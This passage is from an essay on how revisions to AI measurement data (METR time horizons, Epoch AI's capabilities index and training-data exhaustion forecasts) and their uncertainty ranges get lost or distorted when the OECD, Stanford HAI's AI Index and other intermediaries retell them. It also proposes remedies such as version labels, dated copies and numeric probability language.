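More revisions are likely. In one test, METR altered the data for Opus 4.6 so that the model succeeded at every task shorter than 15 minutes. Its estimated time horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered performance was better, because the program could fit a steeper curve when there were no failures on easy tasks. Results depend more on analysis choices as models approach the limit of what the tasks can measure.

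### Which version intermediaries used

The OECD's 2030 scenarios use evidence collected up to October 2025 and came out on 3 February 2026, five days after METR's new version, which left hardly any time to redo the projections. Using the revised figure of 214 minutes for GPT-5 instead of 137 would have raised the projection in the Progress Continues scenario from 24 days to 38. The paper's annex mistakenly gives 217 minutes, which happens to be close to 214, so a reader who checks it against METR's January results may take the error for a rounding difference.

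The UK Government Office for Science had more time before it published its scenarios in June, but it combined METR's corrected 12 hours with the seven-month doubling time from 2025. The four-month doubling time that Newsroom America attributed to METR's "original plot" in November may also come from version 1.1, since 131 days is 4.3 months. An official who collected all three documents would find two doubling times and two starting points, all originally from METR.

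Some time-horizon figures now come from sources other than METR. In October 2026, Nguyen and Fithian recalculated the time horizons of 26 models on the 228 tasks with more flexible curves, which predicted held-out results better. They recommend reading horizons together with diagnostic plots, especially when a benchmark grows to include longer tasks. METR's November update, by Kinniment and colleagues, has an appendix on such diagnostics. An intermediary that writes "GPT-5's time horizon" should now name the version and who calculated it.

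Revisions affect forecasts too. In January, Cotra forecast METR's longest time horizon for 2026. METR changed its tasks 15 days later and its curve fitting in March. A forecast of this kind is partly a forecast of how METR will revise its methods, and whoever scores it in December has to decide which version of the methods to use.

### Epoch AI's capabilities index

Some figures change whenever new data come in, even under fixed rules. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines results from many benchmarks into one score per model. As Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains, its staff estimate the capability of all the models and the difficulty of all the benchmarks at the same time. They then stretch the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. For a model with an estimated capability of $C$, this amounts to

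$$\text{ECI} = 130 + 20 \times \frac{C - C_{\text{Sonnet}}}{C_{\text{GPT-5}} - C_{\text{Sonnet}}}.$$

If new test results lowered the estimate for GPT-5, its score would stay at 150, and the scores of stronger models would rise without anyone retesting them.

On 4 November 2026 Epoch AI also changed how it calculates the ECI, according to *Our latest work*. It now uses a Bayesian model, which produces a range of plausible values for each score, to get better-justified uncertainty estimates and to compare models directly. Intermediaries should therefore give the date of any ECI score they cite, and shouldn't compare a score from October with one from December.

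### How economists keep old data

Economists have had this problem for much longer. In January 2009, the US government first estimated that the economy had shrunk at an annual rate of 3.8% in the last quarter of 2008. By July 2011, it had revised that figure to 8.9%. Someone who uses the later figure to judge decisions made in early 2009 is blaming officials for ignoring an estimate that did not yet exist.

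To avoid this, Dean Croushore and Tom Stark (2001), in *A real-time data set for macroeconomists*, reconstructed what earlier users had seen by collecting the main US series as they stood in the middle of each quarter, starting in November 1965. The Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis runs a similar archive called ALFRED, where anyone can look up the numbers that were available for a series on a past date.

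Using such archives can change a study's conclusions. In *Monetary Policy Rules Based on Real-Time Data* (2001), Athanasios Orphanides showed that a standard rule for setting interest rates produces considerably different recommendations when it is applied to the data available at the time rather than the revised data.

With enough dated copies of a dataset, researchers can also measure the usual size and direction of revisions. The projection of 153 notable models for 2025 is based on one revision because only two editions were compared. Monthly copies of Epoch AI's database would provide dozens of revisions and show whether the 2018 count fell gradually or all at once.

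Epoch AI may already have such copies. According to its older guide, a script saved the whole table to Epoch AI's own online storage on the first day of every month. But Epoch AI's *Downloads* offers the public four current files, each with only the date of its latest update. If the backups still exist, publishing them would take little storage, since the table has fewer than 4,000 models. It would also expose old mistakes, which might embarrass Epoch AI, but statistical agencies have accepted that for decades.

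The comparison with economics has limits. Statistical agencies announce in advance when they will revise GDP, and they call the first estimate an advance estimate, so users expect it to change. Epoch AI and METR have far fewer staff and measure things whose definitions are still unsettled. They can't predict when they will find that their tasks have become too easy, so they can't schedule the resulting revisions in advance.

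### Corrections that don't reach the reader

People sometimes keep using a result after it has been publicly withdrawn. Dmitry Malkov, Ohid Yaqub and Josh Siepel (2023) found in *The spread of retracted research into policy literature* that policy documents had cited about 2.3% of retracted papers. Some documents cited a paper after its retraction, and few of those did so critically.

A retraction is much easier to notice than a change in a database, because the journal publishes a notice and usually marks the paper itself. When Epoch AI removes a 2018 model from its database, nobody notifies the readers of a briefing that used the data. AI figures go out of date so quickly, however, that a newer number may replace an outdated one before anyone corrects it. Figures about the past, such as the 42% decline, are probably the most likely to go uncorrected, since writers have less reason to look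 for a newer version.

Version numbers are the simplest remedy. METR's results page labels version 1.1 as current and keeps version 1.0 as a separate series, so "138 minutes (version 1.0)" remains correct and can be checked. But the March correction has no version number, so two documents can both cite version 1.1 for Opus 4.6 while one gives 14.5 hours and the other gives 12. A label such as 1.1.1 would have prevented this. Until METR adopts one, intermediaries should give the date they copied the figure.

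The OECD publishes *corrigenda*, lists of corrections that give the page, the wrong text and the right text. This format suits the 217-minute error because a single line can show readers that 217 should be 137. If the file were corrected silently, people who had quoted the old number would look as if they had made it up. But a corrigendum helps only those who look for it, and it is the wrong format for late additions. The 2025 edition of the AI Index reported the 61 models then in Epoch AI's file, so there was no misprint to correct, but a note on the download page that the count had since risen to 98 would have been useful.

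*Live links* take readers to the latest data, which is often what an official needs for a decision. But the cited figure can change or disappear, and a changed figure can mislead readers more than a dead link, which makes it obvious that something is missing. Someone who follows a link to Epoch AI's database to check the 61 models will find a different number and may suspect an error in the AI Index.

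The best solution is to link to both a dated copy and the current version. Our World in Data does this by linking its archived charts to the live site for newer data. The suggested citation for its chart of notable models links to a copy from 26 November 2026, and another copy preserves the data from 19 August. A briefing writer can therefore cite the version they saw, and readers can still find the newer data.

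Intermediaries that print their numbers keep a partial archive, even if they don't intend to. The revision of the 2018 count from 51 to 37 is visible only because Stanford HAI had published the old totals a year earlier. If the AI Index were a website with constantly updated charts, hardly anyone would have known about the change.

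## Uncertainty: how ranges and probabilities change in retelling

Language models learn mostly from text people have written and posted online, and developers use more of it every year. Epoch AI has twice forecast when the largest training datasets will match the whole usable stock of such text, giving ranges and probability levels both times. Three editions of the AI Index then reported these forecasts, each with different information about the uncertainty.

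### When the text runs out

*Will we run out of ML data?* (Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues, November 2022) projected the growth of training datasets by two methods. The first extended the historical trend. The second estimated how much compute developers would have and calculated the best amount of data for it. For high-quality text, such as books, scientific papers and some web pages, the first method gave a median run-out date of mid-2024, with a 90% interval from mid-2023 to late 2025. The second gave early 2024, with an interval from early 2023 to spring 2025. Low-quality text would last until about 2032 or 2040, depending on the method.

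The researchers assumed that trends in data use and production would continue, and that nobody would find major new ways to learn more from less data. They called these assumptions unrealistic. They also polled colleagues on whether a lack of data would significantly slow the growth of training compute by 2040, and arrived at a probability of about 20%.

In June 2024, *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024) moved the median date to 2028, with an 80% interval from 2026 to 2032. It estimated the stock at 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% interval of 100 to 1,000 trillion. The team's earlier estimate for high-quality text had been about 10 trillion. Other researchers had since shown that carefully filtered web pages can train models better than curated collections, which raised the estimate fivefold. Others had found that developers can use the same text several times,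 which raised it by a further factor of two to five.

A thirtyfold larger stock delays the date by only about four years because datasets grow so fast. In the full paper by Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, which they first posted in 2022 and rewrote for the new forecast, the growth rate is 0.38 powers of ten a year, or 2.4 times. Ignoring the slow growth of the stock itself,

$$\text{delay in years} \approx \frac{\log_{10}(\text{new stock} / \text{old stock})}{0.38} = \frac{\log_{10}(300/10)}{0.38} \approx 3.9.$$

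The interval from 2026 to 2032 also depends on the assumption that developers choose the mix of model size and data that gets the best performance from their compute. Many developers *overtrain* instead, training a smaller model on more data so that it is cheaper to run. Epoch AI estimates that the text will run out in 2027 if developers use five times the optimal number of tokens per parameter, and in 2025, before the interval begins, if they use a hundred times the optimal number. Meta overtrained Llama 3 70B by a factor of ten.

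### Three editions of the AI Index

Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2024* (2024) used the first forecast, which was then 17 months old. The report states in its text that computer scientists could use up high-quality language data "by 2024". A table beside the text gives both medians with their 90% intervals, so careful readers could find the range.

Readers of the sentence alone can't even tell which deadline it means. If "by 2024" means before the year begins, Epoch AI's intervals imply a chance of roughly 20 to 45%, depending on the method. If it means before the year ends, the chance is roughly 75 to 90%. (These figures assume that the probabilities follow a bell curve on each side of the median.)

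Quach (2024), in *Is there enough text to feed the AI beast?*, reported for the news site Semafor that the largest models could run out of new text "by the end of this year". Quach also quoted Epoch AI's director, Jaime Sevilla, who said that the group had already changed its forecast and expected enough public data for another five or six years. Semafor published the article in the same week that the AI Index came out with an older forecast.

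The 2025 edition is the best of the three. Stanford HAI reports the range from 2026 to 2032 "with an 80% confidence interval", marks the median dates with and without fivefold overtraining on a chart, and correctly explains that filtered web data and repeated use had enlarged the stock. But it also writes that the new projections "differ slightly" from the old ones. The new median is more than two years after the end of both old 90% intervals, which is not a slight difference for someone who had planned around them.

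Stanford HAI also confuses two kinds of stock in the same edition. It describes a chart as showing the "total effective stock" of data, but the chart gives unadjusted figures, including 3,100 trillion tokens for the whole web. That is about ten times Epoch AI's effective stock of 300 trillion, which its researchers calculate by removing low-quality text and then allowing for repeated use. By the formula above, a tenfold error in the stock produces an error of 2.6 years.

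In the 2026 edition, Stanford HAI writes that "under certain assumptions" the depletion date "could fall between 2026 and 2032". The edition links to the same page as the previous year's and gives the same years, but omits the 80% and the median. The sentence contains several hedges ("suggests", "certain assumptions", "estimated", "could") but no probability.

#### What a reader can no longer infer

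A reader who sees the 80% figure knows that Epoch AI left a 20% chance outside the range, presumably about 10% on each side. Without that figure, the same range could represent almost any degree of confidence. Suppose the median is 2028 and the bell-curve assumption holds. If 2026 to 2032 were only a 50% interval, the 80% interval would run from about 2024 to 2036; if it were a 99% interval, the 80% interval would run from about 2027 to 2030. An official deciding whether to prepare for 2034 would get a different answer in each case, because only the wider 80% interval includes that year.

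Dropping the percentage also makes the forecast impossible to score, because no outcome can disprove a claim that something "could" happen. With the percentage, anyone who had enough of Epoch AI's past forecasts could check whether about 80% of the results fell inside its 80% intervals.

Epoch AI made this omission easy, because the summary at the top of its web page and the abstract of the full paper both give 2026 to 2032 without the 80%. The level appears only further down the page, so whoever wrote the 2025 edition must have read past the summary.

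Later retellings lost more detail. The Living Library, a governance website, summarised the 2026 edition's passage without naming Epoch AI, citing "some projections" that placed depletion "as early as sometime between 2026 and 2032". This phrase combines an earliest date with a range, and it is unclear which the writer meant. PBS's *AI gold rush for chatbot training data could run out* (2024) gave the full range in its text, but its headline gave "as early as 2026", the early end of that range.

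### The common losses

The table shows the usual ways uncertainty changes between a source and its retelling. All the examples come from the forecast of when text runs out, and one occurred at Epoch AI itself.

| Change | Original | Retelling |
|---|---|---|
| Interval dropped | The indexed web holds 510 trillion tokens, 95% interval 130 to 2,100 trillion | Stanford HAI, 2025: "approximately 510 trillion" |
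| Probability level dropped | 80% interval from 2026 to 2032 | Stanford HAI, 2026: "between 2026 and 2032" |
| Median read as a date | Medians in early and mid-2024, 90% intervals from 2023 to 2025 | Stanford HAI, 2024: "by 2024" |
| Assumptions dropped | Trends continue; developers don't overtrain | Stanford HAI, 2026: "under certain assumptions" |
| Hedge in place of a number | About a 90% chance by 2032, as the 80% interval implies | Villalobos and colleagues, full paper: "very likely" |
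| One end of the range quoted | 2026 to 2032 | PBS, headline: "as early as 2026" |

In its footnote on computing capacity, Stanford HAI likewise replaced Epoch AI's intervals with a hedge.

A range can also survive and still be misapplied. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which an international group of experts wrote for governments, says that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of 3 a year, and that studies can't rule out anything from 2 to 6. It then says that at the upper end of current estimates, developers could match today's capabilities with 10 to 100 times less compute by 2030. Over four years, however, an annual factor of 6 gives

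$$6^4 = 1{,}296,$$

while factors of 2 and 3 give 16 and 81. The printed range therefore fits the lower and central estimates. A regulator who sets rules by training compute would be planning for a tenth or less of the change that the upper estimate implies.

### Doubts that an interval doesn't include

Epoch AI's first forecast failed because it relied on the stock of high-quality text, such as books, and the researchers later decided that web pages could be used instead. The forecast's intervals didn't account for this change. They showed only how far the date might move if the estimates of dataset growth and the stock of text were somewhat wrong. Even a precise estimate of the stock of high-quality text would have been misleading.

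METR's intervals reflect statistical error, but they don't show whether its tasks resemble real work. Collecting more data usually narrows an interval, but it doesn't resolve doubts about the measure itself and can make readers forget them.

For policy, there is an even larger gap between the date text runs out and the date AI progress slows, if it does. Developers could keep making models bigger without adding data. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that this would be worth up to a hundredfold increase in compute before the gains level off. Developers could also train on images, private data or text that AI models produce. In the 2024 revision, the researchers expect such efforts to succeed. Their 20% estimate from 2022 came closest to a probability of what officials care about, but Stanford HAI left it out of its 2024 discussion and reported the exhaustion dates instead.

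*From AGI to ASI* (2026) lists a "data wall" as a possible bottleneck and says it is unclear how far developers can use generated data to train the next models. That question was still open in June 2026, and knowing the exact date when training data will run out wouldn't settle it.

Reports can also repeat a number after its source has replaced it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts high-quality public text at about 10 trillion tokens, with no range, and says that models already train on datasets approaching this limit. Epoch AI had replaced that figure in 2024 with an estimate of about 300 trillion. Meta trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens that same year, which was already more than the supposed limit. A range around 10 trillion would have helped only if it included 300 trillion.

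Ranges can change quickly between editions of a report. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) said that the largest training runs in 2030 would need 1 to 5 GW of power on current trends. A year later, the report's range was 4 to 16 GW. Neither edition gives a probability level for its range, so readers can't tell whether the first range was too narrow or was never meant to rule out 10 GW.

### Do ranges harm trust or understanding?

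Writers who leave out ranges may fear that stating uncertainty makes a source look unreliable. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020) tested whether it does in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*. They ran five experiments, one of them on the BBC News website, with 5,780 people in total. Participants read figures on subjects such as migration and global warming, with or without a statement of uncertainty. Some statements gave a numerical range, and others said in words that the true number could be higher or lower.

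People noticed the uncertainty, but their trust in the numbers and in the source fell only slightly, and mostly when the uncertainty was expressed in words. The participants were members of the public judging facts about the present, so the result may not hold for officials reading forecasts. If it does, the 2026 AI Index used the worse wording, since "could fall" probably reduces trust at least as much as "80%" and gives readers less information.

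Words for probability also mean different things to different people. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) assigns a probability to each of its terms, so that "very likely" means at least 90%. For *Improving communication of uncertainty in the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change* (2009), David Budescu, Stephen Broomell and Han-Hui Por asked 223 volunteers what probabilities they thought sentences from an IPCC report conveyed. The answers were closer to 50% than the IPCC's definitions, so the volunteers took "very likely" to mean less likely than the IPCC intended and "very unlikely" to mean more likely. Their answers also varied widely, partly with their views on climate change.

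Budescu and colleagues (2014) found the same pattern in *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world*, a study of 25 samples in 24 countries. Printing the numerical range next to each term brought people's answers closer to the IPCC's definitions, which suggests that a glossary elsewhere in the report is not enough.

#### Experiments with policymakers

Officials can react differently from the public. In *COP21 climate negotiators' responses to climate model forecasts* (2017), Valentina Bosetti and colleagues gave policymakers at the 2015 Paris climate conference a summary of model forecasts for global temperature in 2100. The policymakers gave the forecasts less weight than their own previous beliefs, but they revised those beliefs more when they saw the individual models' estimates as well as the statistical range. Business students relied more on the forecasts,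 and seeing the individual estimates made no difference to them. Tests on students may therefore be a poor guide to how officials will read a chart.

Jeffrey Friedman, Jennifer Lerner and Richard Zeckhauser (2017) studied national security professionals in *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision*. Participants who received probabilities as numbers were less willing to support risky actions and more willing to gather further information than those who received them as words. This is evidence against the common worry that numbers make decision-makers overconfident. But when participants estimated probabilities themselves, using numbers did make them more overconfident.

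A third study suggests that printing an interval may not be enough. Eva Vivalt and Aidan Coville (2023), in *How do policymakers update their beliefs?*, found that policymakers at workshops run by development banks paid too little attention to the width of confidence intervals when they revised their beliefs about a programme's effects. They also responded more to good news than to bad. An official who reads "2026 to 2032" may well remember only the midpoint, 2029, and plan for that year alone.

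### The case for one planning figure

An official can reasonably answer that each line of a budget needs a single number and a power station has to be built to a single size. Somebody has to choose a figure, and if the forecaster doesn't, the choice falls to an official who knows less. A wide range also lets each department pick the end that suits it. The OECD's scenarios without probabilities allow the same kind of choice.

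But the best planning figure depends on what a mistake costs, which the forecaster usually doesn't know. Suppose a national library wants to license its digitised books to AI developers once public text runs out. Each year that the archive is ready too early costs €1 million in upkeep, and each year that it is late costs €5 million in lost fees. The library keeps its expected cost lowest by aiming for the date $t$ at which

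$$P(\text{text runs out before } t) = \frac{\text{cost of a year too early}}{\text{cost of a year too early} + \text{cost of a year too late}} = \frac{1}{1+5} \approx 17\%.$$

With Epoch AI's median of 2028 and 80% interval of 2026 to 2032, the library should aim for around the middle of 2026. If the median were the same but the interval ran only from mid-2027 to mid-2028, it could wait until the second half of 2027. Under the original forecast, an agency with the opposite costs, €5 million for each year too early and €1 million for each year too late, should aim for about 2031.

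Two offices can therefore read the same forecast correctly and plan for dates more than four years apart. If an intermediary gives them only "2028", both will probably choose 2028, which is the wrong date for both. The median is the right choice only when being early and being late are equally bad. An office in that position doesn't need the range to choose a date, but can still use it to decide how much money to keep in reserve.

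### Possible remedies

*Fixed probability language* is the most established remedy. Its main advantage is that it makes writers decide what they mean. A shared scale would have shown that "could fall" matches no particular probability. But scales differ between institutions: "likely" means at least 66% to the IPCC and 55 to 75% to British intelligence analysts. An official who reads both can therefore misread the word even when each institution follows its own scale.

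A verbal probability scale loses information even when readers understand it. In *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (2018), Friedman and colleagues rounded 888,328 forecasts from a geopolitical forecasting tournament to the categories that such scales use. Rounding made the forecasts less accurate, especially those of the best forecasters. An intermediary that has a number should print it, and can add the word for readers who prefer one.

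The IPCC also rates the quality of the evidence separately from the probability of the outcome, a practice worth copying. For the text forecast, an intermediary could report the 80% interval and add that confidence in the measure is low because researchers still disagree about which data count.

Including ranges in headline findings would help people who read only those findings. Stanford HAI's sentence in the 2026 edition has 22 words, and this version has 19: "In 2024, Epoch AI saw an 80% chance of depletion between 2026 and 2032 if trends continued (median 2028)." It restores the probability, the median, the main assumption and the year of the forecast. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives an example of probabilities in prose for policymakers, reporting that AI forecasting experts gave a median chance of 20%, and superforecasters 8%, that AI would soon make six years' worth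 of progress in two years.

Given Vivalt and Coville's results, some officials will ignore the range even when it is in the headline. An intermediary could also state one consequence of the range for a plan. For example, a plan that fails if text lasts beyond 2032 has about a 10% chance of failing. This takes more work, but readers don't need to know what an interval is to understand it.

A statement of what would change the estimate is probably the most useful remedy for forecasts that depend on unsettled science. Epoch AI's estimates for overtraining, for example, show officials that the date moves closer if developers start training small models on far more data. Such statements can also cover doubts that no interval includes. In 2022, Villalobos and colleagues wrote that developers might learn to extract high-quality data from low-quality sources. That is roughly what happened, and it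 is one of the two reasons the date moved to 2028. If Stanford HAI had included that possibility in its 2024 edition, readers would have known which news to watch for.
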